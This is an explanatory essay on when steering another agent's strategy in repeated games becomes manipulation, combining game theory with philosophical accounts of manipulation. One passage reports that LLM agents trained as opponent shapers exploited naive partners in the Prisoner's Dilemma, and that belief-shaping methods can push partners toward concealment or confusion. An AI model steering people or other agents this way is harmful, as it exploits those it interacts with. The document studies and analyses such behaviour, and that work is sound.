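# When steering a partner's strategy counts as manipulation

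## Steering, adapting and the games used as examples

When two agents interact repeatedly, steering means acting to change the other agent's strategy. Adapting means taking that strategy as given and finding the best reply. The agents may be people, firms, governments or computer programs, and their interests may be shared or opposed. Teachers, negotiators, parents and swindlers all steer. Much of what they do is ordinary influence and some of it is manipulation, but philosophers have not agreed on a test for distinguishing the two. Engineers now build artificial agents that learn to steer, so any such test must also cover agents very unlike the people philosophers had in mind.

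Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already described the idea in human adversaries who watch and interpret one another, each "acting with a view to the expectations that he creates". Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, give a modern example. An autonomous car has to slow the human driver behind it near roadworks, and meets the same driver on every day's commute. At first the driver is cautious and brakes when the car does. A car that merely adapts learns that braking works, so it brakes. The driver sees it slow down for no visible reason and overtakes it the next day. A car that steers takes the next day into account, so it first earns the driver's trust and slows down gradually when there is traffic ahead.

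In Xie and colleagues' model, the partner's next strategy depends on its present strategy and on what happened at the last meeting. An adapting agent maximises its reward within each meeting, while the steering agent maximises the sum over all meetings, with later ones counting somewhat less. The steering agent learns to influence its partner because some of the partner's strategies bring it more reward, not because influence itself is rewarded. With the same method, a robot arm learned to play air hockey by leading its opponent to aim where the arm blocked best, which put the opponent at a disadvantage.

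An agent can also steer its partner in order to adapt to it. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021), the agent earns extra reward when its partner's strategy changes little from one interaction to the next, because a stable strategy is easier to respond to well.

### The Stag Hunt

Game theory has terms for describing such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs. A strategy is a full plan for what a player does every time it has to choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone.

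In the Stag Hunt, two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. In the version that Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave to pairs of large language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. With these payoffs, hunting hare guarantees only 1, because the hare hunter gets 3 only if the partner hunts stag. The paper still describes the hare as the guaranteed reward, which is how the story is usually told.

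Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is one too, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 1 to 0. Which of the two choices is better for a hunter depends on how likely the partner is to hunt stag. Call that probability p:

- hunting stag pays 4p on average;
- hunting hare pays 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p.

Hunting stag has the higher expected score only when 2p is more than 1, which means the hunter must think the partner more than 50% likely to hunt stag too. Two hunters who doubt each other will keep hunting hares for 1 point each, and each is right to do so given what the other is doing.

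Learning by trial and error does not get them out of this. A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings and shifts towards whatever has earned it more points. Suppose that one hunter is such a learner and expects its partner to hunt stag as often as it did in the last ten rounds, and that the partner hunted hare in all ten. If the partner also merely adapts, both hunt hare for the next twenty rounds and earn 20 points each. If the partner instead hunts stag in every round, it earns nothing for the first six. By then it has hunted stag in six of the last ten rounds, so the learner switches to stag, and both earn 4 points in each of the remaining fourteen. The steering partner ends with 56 points and the learner with 74. An agent that only adapts would never have started hunting stag, because hare was the better reply in each of the first six rounds.

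Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent cannot directly change other agents' strategies, but its actions are part of what they learn from. When a game has several equilibria, and some are better than others for everyone, those actions can affect which equilibrium the agents end up learning.

### Ways to get a partner to hunt stag

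A player can raise the partner's estimate of p through patient demonstration or, more easily, by announcing "I will hunt stag" and meaning it. But a player who intends to hunt hare has a reason to say the same thing, since a hare hunter gets 3 instead of 1 if the partner goes after the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that, for this reason, an agreement to play the better equilibrium in games of this kind gives no information about what the players will do.

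Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. One member of each pair marked on a slip of paper what they intended to play, and then both chose. The games were Stag Hunts with thresholds of two thirds, five sixths and seven eighths, all stricter than 50%. Senders announced the stag-like choice 95% of the time, and in 282 of those 315 cases both players then made it. Without messages, players made it only 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the game. Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player earns more by breaking their word. In that game, 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate, but only 12% of them did.

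So people do believe announcements that are worth keeping, though it is less clear how firmly. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players make announcements and compared two games. In one, the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain from a false promise. After both players had announced the better equilibrium, they followed through in 96% of choices in this game and 50% in the other, which had Aumann's structure.

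A binding commitment removes the doubt. If a hunter lets his partner see him leave his snares at home, the partner knows he can't catch a hare, so the partner's best response is to hunt the stag. Schelling developed the idea that an actor can gain by limiting its own choices in advance (Econlib, *Thomas Schelling*). A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can get by committing openly to a strategy when the other player then responds as well as it can. In the Stag Hunt, this value is 4.

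Payments can have a similar effect. Suppose the steerer promises to hand over 2 points if it hunts hare. Hare then earns it 1 point if the partner hunts stag and −1 if the partner hunts hare, while stag earns it 4 or 0. Stag is now the steerer's better choice whatever the partner does, and the partner can see that. A bonus paid to the partner for hunting stag leaves the partner's estimate of p unchanged but lowers the estimate it needs to choose stag. A bonus of half a point lowers that threshold from 50% to 25%, and with a bonus above 1 point the partner doesn't need to trust the steerer at all.

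The steerer can also lie by claiming to have left its snares at home when they are in its bag. If the partner believes this and hunts stag while the steerer takes a hare, the partner gets 0 and the steerer gets 3. The steerer would have got 4 by actually leaving the snares at home, so the lie mainly suits a steerer who doubts that it will work. The steerer could instead lie that the hares have left the valley this year. If the partner believes this and they both hunt stag, each gets 4.

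At first sight, the honest announcement, the demonstration and the commitment are legitimate, payment is legitimate at least when it is open, and lying is not. The results alone cannot justify these judgments, because the lie about the hares leaves the partner exactly as well off as the honest announcement does, and far better off than no steering at all. Anyone who condemns the lie has to explain why it matters how a belief came about when the belief benefited its holder. An explanation based on the falsehood does not cover steering that involves no statements, which can greatly harm the partner in games other than the Stag Hunt.

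### Three games in which interests conflict

The table gives the payoffs Garcia Segura and colleagues set for the other standard games, with the Stag Hunt for comparison. In each pair, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| Game (action X / action Y) | Both play X | 1 plays X, 2 plays Y | 1 plays Y, 2 plays X | Both play Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
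| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken (swerve / go straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Matching Pennies (heads / tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one visibly throws away the steering wheel, that driver is committed to going straight, and the other can only swerve for a payoff of 1 or crash for −5. If the other swerves, the committed driver gets 3. Visible commitment also helped the stag hunters, and it is just as open and truthful here, but this time the partner has good reason to wish that nobody had used it.

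In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better to defect whatever it believes its partner will do, because defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Steering therefore has to work across rounds. For example, a player may commit to cooperating until its partner first defects, then defecting in every later round. The partner would gain 1 point by defecting but lose 2 in each round that follows, so it does better to cooperate, at least until the last round.

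In Matching Pennies, the players cannot both gain. Player 1 wins when the coins match and player 2 wins when they differ, so a player who openly commits to one side loses every time. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, and each gets an average payoff of 0.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language models on all four games. In the Stag Hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 points a round, because nine runs in ten ended with both hunting hare. When the researchers replaced one of them with a shaper, an agent that learns from the effect of its play on the other's learning, both players averaged 3.96. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10, whereas two naive learners had earned 1 each. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly withdrew its own cooperation. It told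 no lies, since its only legal output was a single letter for its move. Its behaviour resembled the patient demonstration in the Stag Hunt, but here the partner learned to play in a way that earned it almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues also make a theoretical point: if the other agents learn in a flawed or biased way, an agent may be able to steer them to a result that is better for itself than any equilibrium. Steering that works on beliefs can likewise serve different ends. With the method in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), the reward function determines whether a partner's beliefs move towards cooperation, concealment or confusion.

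### Three meanings of "manipulation"

Three fields use the word "manipulation" for different things, which is part of the difficulty. In social choice theory, which studies voting rules and other ways of turning many preferences into one decision, it means misreporting one's preferences to get a better result. Suppose four voters put Adams first, three put Baker first, and two prefer Clark to Baker and Baker to Adams. If everyone votes honestly and the most votes win, Adams wins with four. Clark's two supporters can manipulate the rule by voting for Baker, who then wins with five and whom they prefer to Adams. In a sealed auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder does the same if she offers 80 for a painting that is worth 100 to her. Neither case has to involve influencing anyone's thinking, and many people would see nothing wrong with either.

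Biologists use "manipulation" for influence that benefits the sender of a signal. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that natural selection shapes signals to change the receiver's behaviour to the sender's advantage. Where two animals' interests conflict, they saw exaggerated displays as attempts to get the receiver to act against its own interests, and they argued that receivers evolve resistance in return. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require intention, and if benefit to the sender is enough, it doesn't require harm either. On that broad reading, the patient stag hunter manipulates its partner because the hunter ends with 56 points instead of 20, even though the partner ends with 74.

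In ethics, calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another, and who has run out of reasons to give her. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call such tactics manipulation and distinguish them from both coercion and rational persuasion, though they disagree about particular cases. Whether a steered partner has been wronged is a question about manipulation in this ethical sense. The entry separates the identification question of which influences are manipulative from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Answering the evaluation question requires some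 answer to the identification question, because nobody can explain why manipulating Tonya is wrong without some idea of which of Irving's tactics are manipulative.

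## What philosophers count as manipulation

Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is too broad an answer to the identification question. A candidate who wears a suit to a job interview wants to make an impression, but one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is like at work, so he is not giving the interviewer a good reason to hire him. Still, hardly anyone would say that he manipulates her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against definitions based on non-rational influence, along with graphic warnings about smoking and moral appeals that ask people to imagine themselves on the receiving end. A usable definition has to exclude such cases and still include the clear cases of manipulation.

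Philosophers mostly argue about definitions by looking for counterexamples. The candidate in the suit is one, and three others are also useful.

- Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, poses as Othello's friend while he sets out to destroy him. He plants a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, and feeds the jealousy that follows.
- Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father Mike thinks she should save her money. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels very guilty and cancels.
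- The hunter in the Stag Hunt lies that the hares have left the valley, and his partner ends up with 4 points instead of 1.

### Influence the target does not see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They reason that people who know somebody wants to sway them can discount or resist the attempt, while people who don't know carry out someone else's plan and think the decision was their own. Suppose someone who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight plans to spend the evening drinking, and friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know the drinker will see them. The articles may be accurate, and the drinker already agrees that staying sober would be better. On this definition, the friends are still manipulating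 the drinker, who doesn't know why they posted the articles.

The definition fits Iago well, but it does not easily cover a teenager who nags for a new phone or a group of adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Both are standard examples of manipulation, yet the target will almost certainly notice them. Janice, too, may know exactly what her father is doing. Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. They argue that the influence is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and that if she can resist but gives in, she has made her own decision, though for a bad reason. But coercion is too strong a word for a worried father's complaints, and saying only that Janice acted on a bad reason seems to leave out what Mike did to bring that about.

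Awareness also doesn't always protect people in the way the definition supposes. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, imagines Megan flirting with a shop assistant in front of her boyfriend and winking at her boyfriend as she does it. He knows she only wants to make him jealous, but he feels jealous anyway.

Some philosophers say instead that the manipulator must hide the intention behind the influence. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that make their intentions deniable. These accounts also fit Iago, but not the nagging teenager, whose intention is obvious. The lie about the hares is hard to fit too, because the hunter is open about wanting both of them to hunt stag and hides only his intention to say something false.

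### Influence that damages the target's thinking

Other accounts define manipulation by a fault it causes in the target's thinking. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin described it in 2018 as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In a 2025 paper, Massimo Renzo argued that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

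An advantage of these accounts is that they allow for manipulation that leaves the target's reasoning working. Iago, for example, depends on Othello's ability to draw conclusions from a handkerchief. This idea is central to Renzo's view, which holds that the manipulator uses the target's capacity to act on reasons to defeat her own attempt to use that capacity well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which reasons all such accounts refer to, since philosophers distinguish objective from subjective reasons, moral from prudential ones, and several more. The lie about the hares shows why this matters. Hunting stag is sensible given what the partner believes, so she responds perfectly to her subjective reasons. The facts also favour the stag, because the other hunter really is going after it and she gets 4 points by joining him instead of 3 by taking a hare. But she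 hunts stag because she falsely believes there are no hares. Renzo's clause about doing the right thing for the wrong reason covers this case. Under an account based only on whether she did what she had most reason to do, the lie would not count as manipulation.

The trickery account is more specific about the fault. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. Desires should follow the person's view of what she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Noggle compares these states to levers, which the manipulator moves away from their proper settings. Claudia Mills gave a closely related account a year earlier, in which the manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as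 good ones.

In a variation on Janice's story that Barnhill calls "Guilt Talk", Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that she did wrong and should return it, and she feels very guilty and gives it back. The trickery account can explain why only the first weekend looks manipulative. An embezzler ought to feel guilty, but a daughter going on holiday has little to feel guilty about. Openness and the appeal to feeling can't explain the difference, since the influence is just as open in both cases and works through the same emotion.

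Whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on whose ideals set the standard. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's. If Mike sincerely believes that a good daughter would feel terrible about going to Brazil, he is not trying to give Janice a faulty emotion, so by this test he does not manipulate her. Hanna would measure the fault objectively. Mike would then be manipulating Janice even if he is sincere, but a person who passes on a false rumour in good faith might also count as a manipulator.

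Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In a pair of invented cases, a vice-president wins over an insecure president by flattering his image of himself as tough, while an adviser tells the same president that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. Both may lead him to give the wrong considerations too much weight, but only the flattery strikes her as manipulation, because the adviser appeals to something the president wants for himself. She therefore adds that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in the target's self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. The lie about the hares meets this condition because of the word "typically". The false belief happened to earn the partner 3 extra points, but being wrong about one's options is usually against one's self-interest.

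A larger difficulty for the trickery account is that some tactics need no trickery. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband, Mark, who cooks badly and tells his wife Carola to eat her lunch or he will hurt himself. If he means it, Carola has no false belief, and her alarm is appropriate. Klenk also describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. A defender of the trickery account could reply that she wants voters to believe falsely that she is sincere, but that reply doesn't apply to Mark. Klenk concludes that manipulators are people who don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the target.

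### Pressure, and attempts to combine it with trickery

Mark's threat fits the pressure account, which places manipulation between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves the most. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so the doctor has pressured him without coercing him.

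Nagging, peer pressure and Mike's weekend of complaints all belong on this scale. Iago is harder to place, since he succeeds without making refusal any worse for Othello. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure can accept that, because they claim only that non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation and allow that manipulation can take other forms.

If non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation, a good deal of ordinary strategy is manipulative. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player can pressure a partner by threatening to answer a first defection by defecting in every later round. This player would count as manipulating the partner, even though the partner knows the terms and both do better under them.

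Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper, one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation, contains a way to narrow the claim. He began with the thesis that a person attempts to manipulate someone if and only if they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it aims at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Under this definition, the threat to defect no longer counts as manipulation, because it works on any partner who can add up the payoffs. Mike's guilt trip counts if he is relying on Janice's inability to bear her parents' distress.

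Rudinow defines manipulation as either deception or playing on a weakness. This covers the variety of cases better than trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why the two belong under one word. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion, which may describe many real manipulators. For example, a friend who exaggerates how much everyone will despise you for leaving early is using both. But people also use the word for peer pressure without deception and for misdirection without pressure.

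Noggle offered a way to unite them in his 2025 book on manipulation. On his Mistake Account, an influence is manipulative if it operates by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure works, he claims, when the target chooses against her own better judgement, and this weakness of will (akrasia) is also a kind of mistake. Janice, for example, may still think that going to Brazil is best, and cancel only because she cannot stand feeling guilty for another day.

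The account holds only if pressure always works this way, and Shlomo Cohen, who has also written a book on manipulation, has questioned whether it does. Carola's lunch shows why one might doubt it. She may calmly decide that a bad meal is worth enduring to keep her husband from harming himself. She then acts on her better judgement, and it is hard to find any mistake in what she does. Noggle could say that in that case Mark is only threatening her, not manipulating her. But then whether the same words were manipulation would depend on how firm Carola's will is.

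### Giving up on a definition

Felicia Ackerman concluded in 1995 that manipulation can't be defined in the usual way. She listed sixteen conditions related to manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, subtlety, ulterior motives, shrewdness and benefit to the manipulator. She argued that none of them is either necessary or sufficient. Some combinations amount to manipulation and others don't, and the concept is too vague to settle every case in between. Barnhill defended a definition of her own, but joked that she would switch to Ackerman's view once readers had raised their counterexamples.

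Cohen's 2025 book develops the idea. He thinks people see an influence as manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a mechanism. How apt that is depends on several features: an intention to influence in this mechanical way, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. Most of these come in degrees, so manipulation does too. Iago's influence has every feature to a high degree. Mike exploits a vulnerability and gets a result Janice didn't want, but he does it openly, and some families would expect such weekends. Everybody expects a suit at an interview.

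Such a view can accommodate almost any counterexample, but it doesn't give clear answers in disputed cases. Two people might agree that the lie about the hares is not transparent and has a welcome effect, yet disagree about whether it is manipulation, and they could not use Cohen's list to decide who is right. Barnhill has since recommended a more practical approach for applied ethics, which is to identify the feature that made people suspicious and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. The debate over definitions continues, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue for September 2026 made up of four articles by Noggle and Cohen.

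### The accounts applied to the four cases

The table applies the wording of each account to the four cases. Where an answer depends on a detail, the table gives the detail.

| Account | Iago | Mike's guilt trip | Dressing up for an interview | Lie about the hares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No, if Janice sees what he is doing | No | Yes, unless the partner could easily check |
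| Interference with reasons | Yes | Yes, if he means the guilt to distort her decision | Only if he means to make the interviewer judge worse | Yes for Renzo; otherwise depends on which reasons count |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted (for Noggle in 1996, in Mike's own view) | Only if he wants to create a false impression | Yes |
| Pressure | No verdict | Yes | No verdict | No verdict |
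| Deception or playing on a weakness | Yes | Yes, if he plays on a weakness of hers | Only if he deceives or plays on a weakness for good clothes | Yes |
| Induced mistake | Yes | Yes, if her guilt is unwarranted or she acts against her own judgement | Only if the suit works by causing a mistake | Yes |
| Cluster of features | Clear case | Fairly close | Remote | Somewhere between |

Iago's case does little to help choose between the accounts because it has nearly every feature they mention. The guilt trip is more useful because anyone who is sure that Mike manipulates Janice in plain sight has to reject the hidden-influence account. Wearing the suit mostly doesn't count as manipulation because interviewers expect it and allow for it. If a candidate hired an expensive suit because he had heard that this particular interviewer can't resist one, several answers in the suit column would change.

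The partner's gain from the lie about the hares makes little difference in the last column. Most of these definitions depend on how the influence works rather than what the target gets out of it, so under them a lie that earns her 4 points is as manipulative as one that earns her nothing. Only Barnhill's amendment and Cohen's list include the result, as one consideration among several. Calling the lie manipulative does not settle whether the hunter did wrong, because many philosophers think a good enough justification can defeat or outweigh the presumption that manipulation is wrong.

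Calling the lie manipulation also assumes that lying is a way of manipulating. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, complains that neither "deception" nor "manipulation" has an agreed meaning. In earlier work he distinguished the two by the method that produces the false belief, so a blunt lie could deceive the partner without manipulating her.

### Manipulating the situation

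In all four cases, the influence works on what somebody believes or feels. Rudinow's best-known example, which Noggle (2021) quotes at length in *Manipulation in Politics*, includes a target who isn't influenced in that way. A man called Smith asks for a bed in a psychiatric clinic, saying that he has had another terrible fight with his wife and will end up drunk and brawling if he has to leave. The person in charge of admissions refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who believe they have talked him down. They suggest keeping him overnight for observation, and he gets a bed.

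In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the person on duty is a psychiatrist whose hospital's rules require her to admit a patient when the police request it. Smith has fooled the police, but the psychiatrist knows what he wants and how he got it. She admits him because he has arranged matters so that the rules leave her no choice.

Rudinow thought it intuitively beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the police and the clinic, but most of the definitions cover only what he did to the police. Smith hides nothing from the psychiatrist and gives her no faulty belief or emotion. Nor does he lead her into a mistake, because the rules require her to admit him. He does put her under pressure. Rudinow's own definition may also cover her case, since it includes influencing someone "by means of deception" and does not require the deceived person to be the one whose behaviour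 changes.

Noggle calls what Smith does to the police "psychological manipulation" and what he does to the psychiatrist "situational manipulation". The difference is like that between a trick and a trap. A trick leaves all the options in place and gets the target to pick the wrong one, whereas a trap removes options. Traps often need some trickery too, because they work best when the target doesn't see them.

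Smith changes the psychiatrist's situation so that she makes a different decision. Other situational tactics change the outcome without changing anyone's decisions. When a party redraws electoral districts in its own favour, each citizen can vote as before and the party still wins more seats. The political scientist William Riker coined "heresthetic" in 1986 for the art of "structuring the world so you can win". One of his examples is the chairman of a flying club who arranged a series of votes on which planes to lease so that his favourite would win.

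An invented example shows how this is possible. Three members choose between planes A, B and C. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. In two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two to one. A chairman who wants A puts B against C first. B wins, and then loses to A. He could get C by starting with A against B, or B by starting with A against C. Nobody has to lie or change their mind, and everyone may know what he is doing.

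Riker saw nothing wrong with this, because the club had no single group preference to thwart and no order of voting was neutral. He asked why the chairman should have to choose an order that worked against him. Noggle finds the argument less convincing for electoral districts. Even if no map is uniquely correct, some maps represent voters roughly in proportion to their numbers, while others leave a group with almost no representation. He suggests that situational manipulation may be a kind of power grab, in which someone exploits rules for a purpose they were not meant to serve. Smith's case fits this description, because the rule about police requests presumably exists to help people in danger and he uses it to get a bed for the night.

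Influencing a person is hard to separate from changing their situation. Mills distinguishes changes to the external features of a choice from changes to how the chooser sees it, and calls only some of the second kind "manipulation". But Iago deceives Othello by changing something external, where a handkerchief is left. Emotional blackmail changes the target's options, since she can no longer refuse and keep the friendship, and it feels at least as personal as planting the handkerchief.

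Barnhill distinguishes manipulating a person from manipulating a situation by how well the target responds. Someone manipulates a person by changing the surroundings to produce a faulty response, as in the handkerchief case, or when a house-seller bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers keener. Someone manipulates a situation by changing the surroundings so that the response he wants becomes the ideal one. In her example, a couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. Agreeing to go may now be the reluctant partner's best response.

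### Changing another player's incentives

Steering in games often resembles the camping-trip case. A hunter who leaves his snares at home, a driver who throws away the steering wheel and a player who offers a bonus all change the outcomes of the partner's choices. The partner then does what is best under the new conditions, with true beliefs and sound reasoning. If manipulation always requires a fault in the target's thinking, no open change of incentives can be manipulation, however badly the partner fares. But if changing someone's options to get one's way were enough, every employer who pays overtime would be a manipulator.

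The cases differ in which outcomes the partner loses. A bonus of half a point for hunting stag takes nothing from her, since each of her possible payoffs stays the same or goes up. The hunter without snares removes two of her possible outcomes, but only those worth 0 and 1, and she keeps those worth 4 and 3. The driver without a steering wheel comes closest to setting a trap, because he removes his partner's two best outcomes. But a loss of good options can't be the whole test, since someone who buys the last house on a street also takes an option away from everyone else who wanted it. Under Noggle's suggestion, we would also ask whether the driver is misusing some rule, and the bare game of Chicken has no rule about steering wheels.

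The distinction is harder to apply when the partner is a naive learner. The hunter who went after the stag for six rounds, until his partner joined him, changed her situation by affecting what she earned in each round. The same six moves were also her only evidence of what he would do next, and she based her strategy on them, so he could not have separated his effect on her situation from his effect on her strategy.

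## Signals, promises and selective evidence

The hunter who went after the stag for six rounds caught nothing and gave up the 6 points he would have earned from hares, which gave his partner evidence of his plan. He could have announced the plan in the first round without giving up any points, but then she would have had to decide whether to believe him. A steerer can also tell his partner only true things and choose which of them she learns.

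### Signals that cost something

The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s how a cost can make a signal credible. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes the kind of problem he had in mind. Sally applies to Rayco, which has a demanding job and an undemanding one. Rayco wants to give her the demanding job only if her ability is high. That job is worth 2 to her whatever her ability, while the undemanding job is worth 0 to her if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. She therefore prefers the demanding job and would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

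Now suppose a course takes effort that lowers an able person's payoff by 1 and a less able person's by 3. An able Sally who takes the course and gets the demanding job ends up with 1 rather than 0. A less able Sally who did the same would end up with −1, so she does better to skip the course and take the undemanding job for 1. Rayco can trust the certificate even if the course teaches nothing, because only an able Sally gains from taking it. The effort alone wouldn't make the certificate credible if less able people also found the course worth taking.

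A hunter in the Stag Hunt could use the same logic by burning 2.5 points in front of his partner before they choose. If he then hunted hare, he would end up with at most 0.5, when he could have guaranteed himself at least 1 by keeping his points and hunting hare. Burning them makes sense only if he means to hunt stag and expects her to join him, which leaves him with 1.5. A partner who works this out will hunt stag too. The amount has to be between 2 and 3 points. With less, a hare hunter might also gain by burning it, and with more, even a successful stag hunt would leave him with less than the 1 point he could have guaranteed himself.

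This hardly seems like manipulation, because the partner reaches a true belief by reasoning soundly about something the hunter did openly. But the method is wasteful, because an honest hunter has to destroy 2.5 points to distinguish himself from a dishonest one.

### Promises that cost nothing

Farrell and Rabin think people share most information through ordinary talk. Economists call talk "cheap" when it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and doesn't bind the speaker. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, if able applicants would be bored in an undemanding job and less able ones would be overwhelmed in a demanding job, an employer can simply ask applicants which job suits them. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it exactly when it is true.

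Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can also be partly informative when interests partly conflict. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she would like Rayco to think it is 10 points higher than it is. If Rayco believed exact figures, she would add 10, and if Rayco subtracted 10 to compensate, she would add 20. But she can truthfully tell Rayco whether her ability is above or below 30. Rayco then estimates it at 65 or 15, the middle of each range. If her ability is 20, she would like Rayco to think it is 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would keep her truthful, and Rayco would learn nothing from what she said.

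Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker will still want to keep it once the listener believes it. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a hunter whose partner believes him gets 4 by keeping his word and 3 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signalling, as Aumann pointed out, because a hunter who means to hunt hare also wants to be believed.

Suppose the partner thinks there is a 40% chance that he means to hunt stag. If he would make the announcement whatever he meant to do, her estimate stays at 40% when she hears it. Stag would then earn her 1.6 on average and hare 1.8, so she hunts hare. But suppose that half of those who mean to hunt hare dislike lying and keep quiet. Out of 100 hunters, 40 would make the announcement truthfully and 30 falsely, so on hearing it she should put the chance at 57% and hunt stag. A little honesty among hare hunters is enough to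 make the announcement worth believing, which also benefits the 30 who lie. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests they should.

The economist Joseph Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses his move before he speaks, but less clearly so if he speaks first. Announcing stag can lead a speaker who hasn't yet chosen to hunt it, because he expects his partner to believe him. Charness tested this by reversing the order in one of his Stag Hunts. Both players made the stag-like choice in 88% of pairs when senders wrote their message first, in 38% when they chose first, and in 13% when there were no messages. Among senders who announced the stag-like choice, 4% chose something else when they wrote first, compared with 43% when they chose first. Results varied widely between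 groups when senders chose first, and on Charness's most cautious statistical test, that treatment did not differ significantly from play without messages.

Cheap talk that helps both players can also hurt people outside the game. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a firm proposes to its only rival that they both cut output. If they do, both earn more and their customers pay more. The firm has steered its rival honestly and to the rival's advantage, so the proposal would pass a test that covers only the steered partner.

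### An honest investigation designed to convict

A steerer who never says anything false can still mislead by leaving things out. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The listener could at least object to the omission. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a harder case, in which the steerer reports everything he finds.

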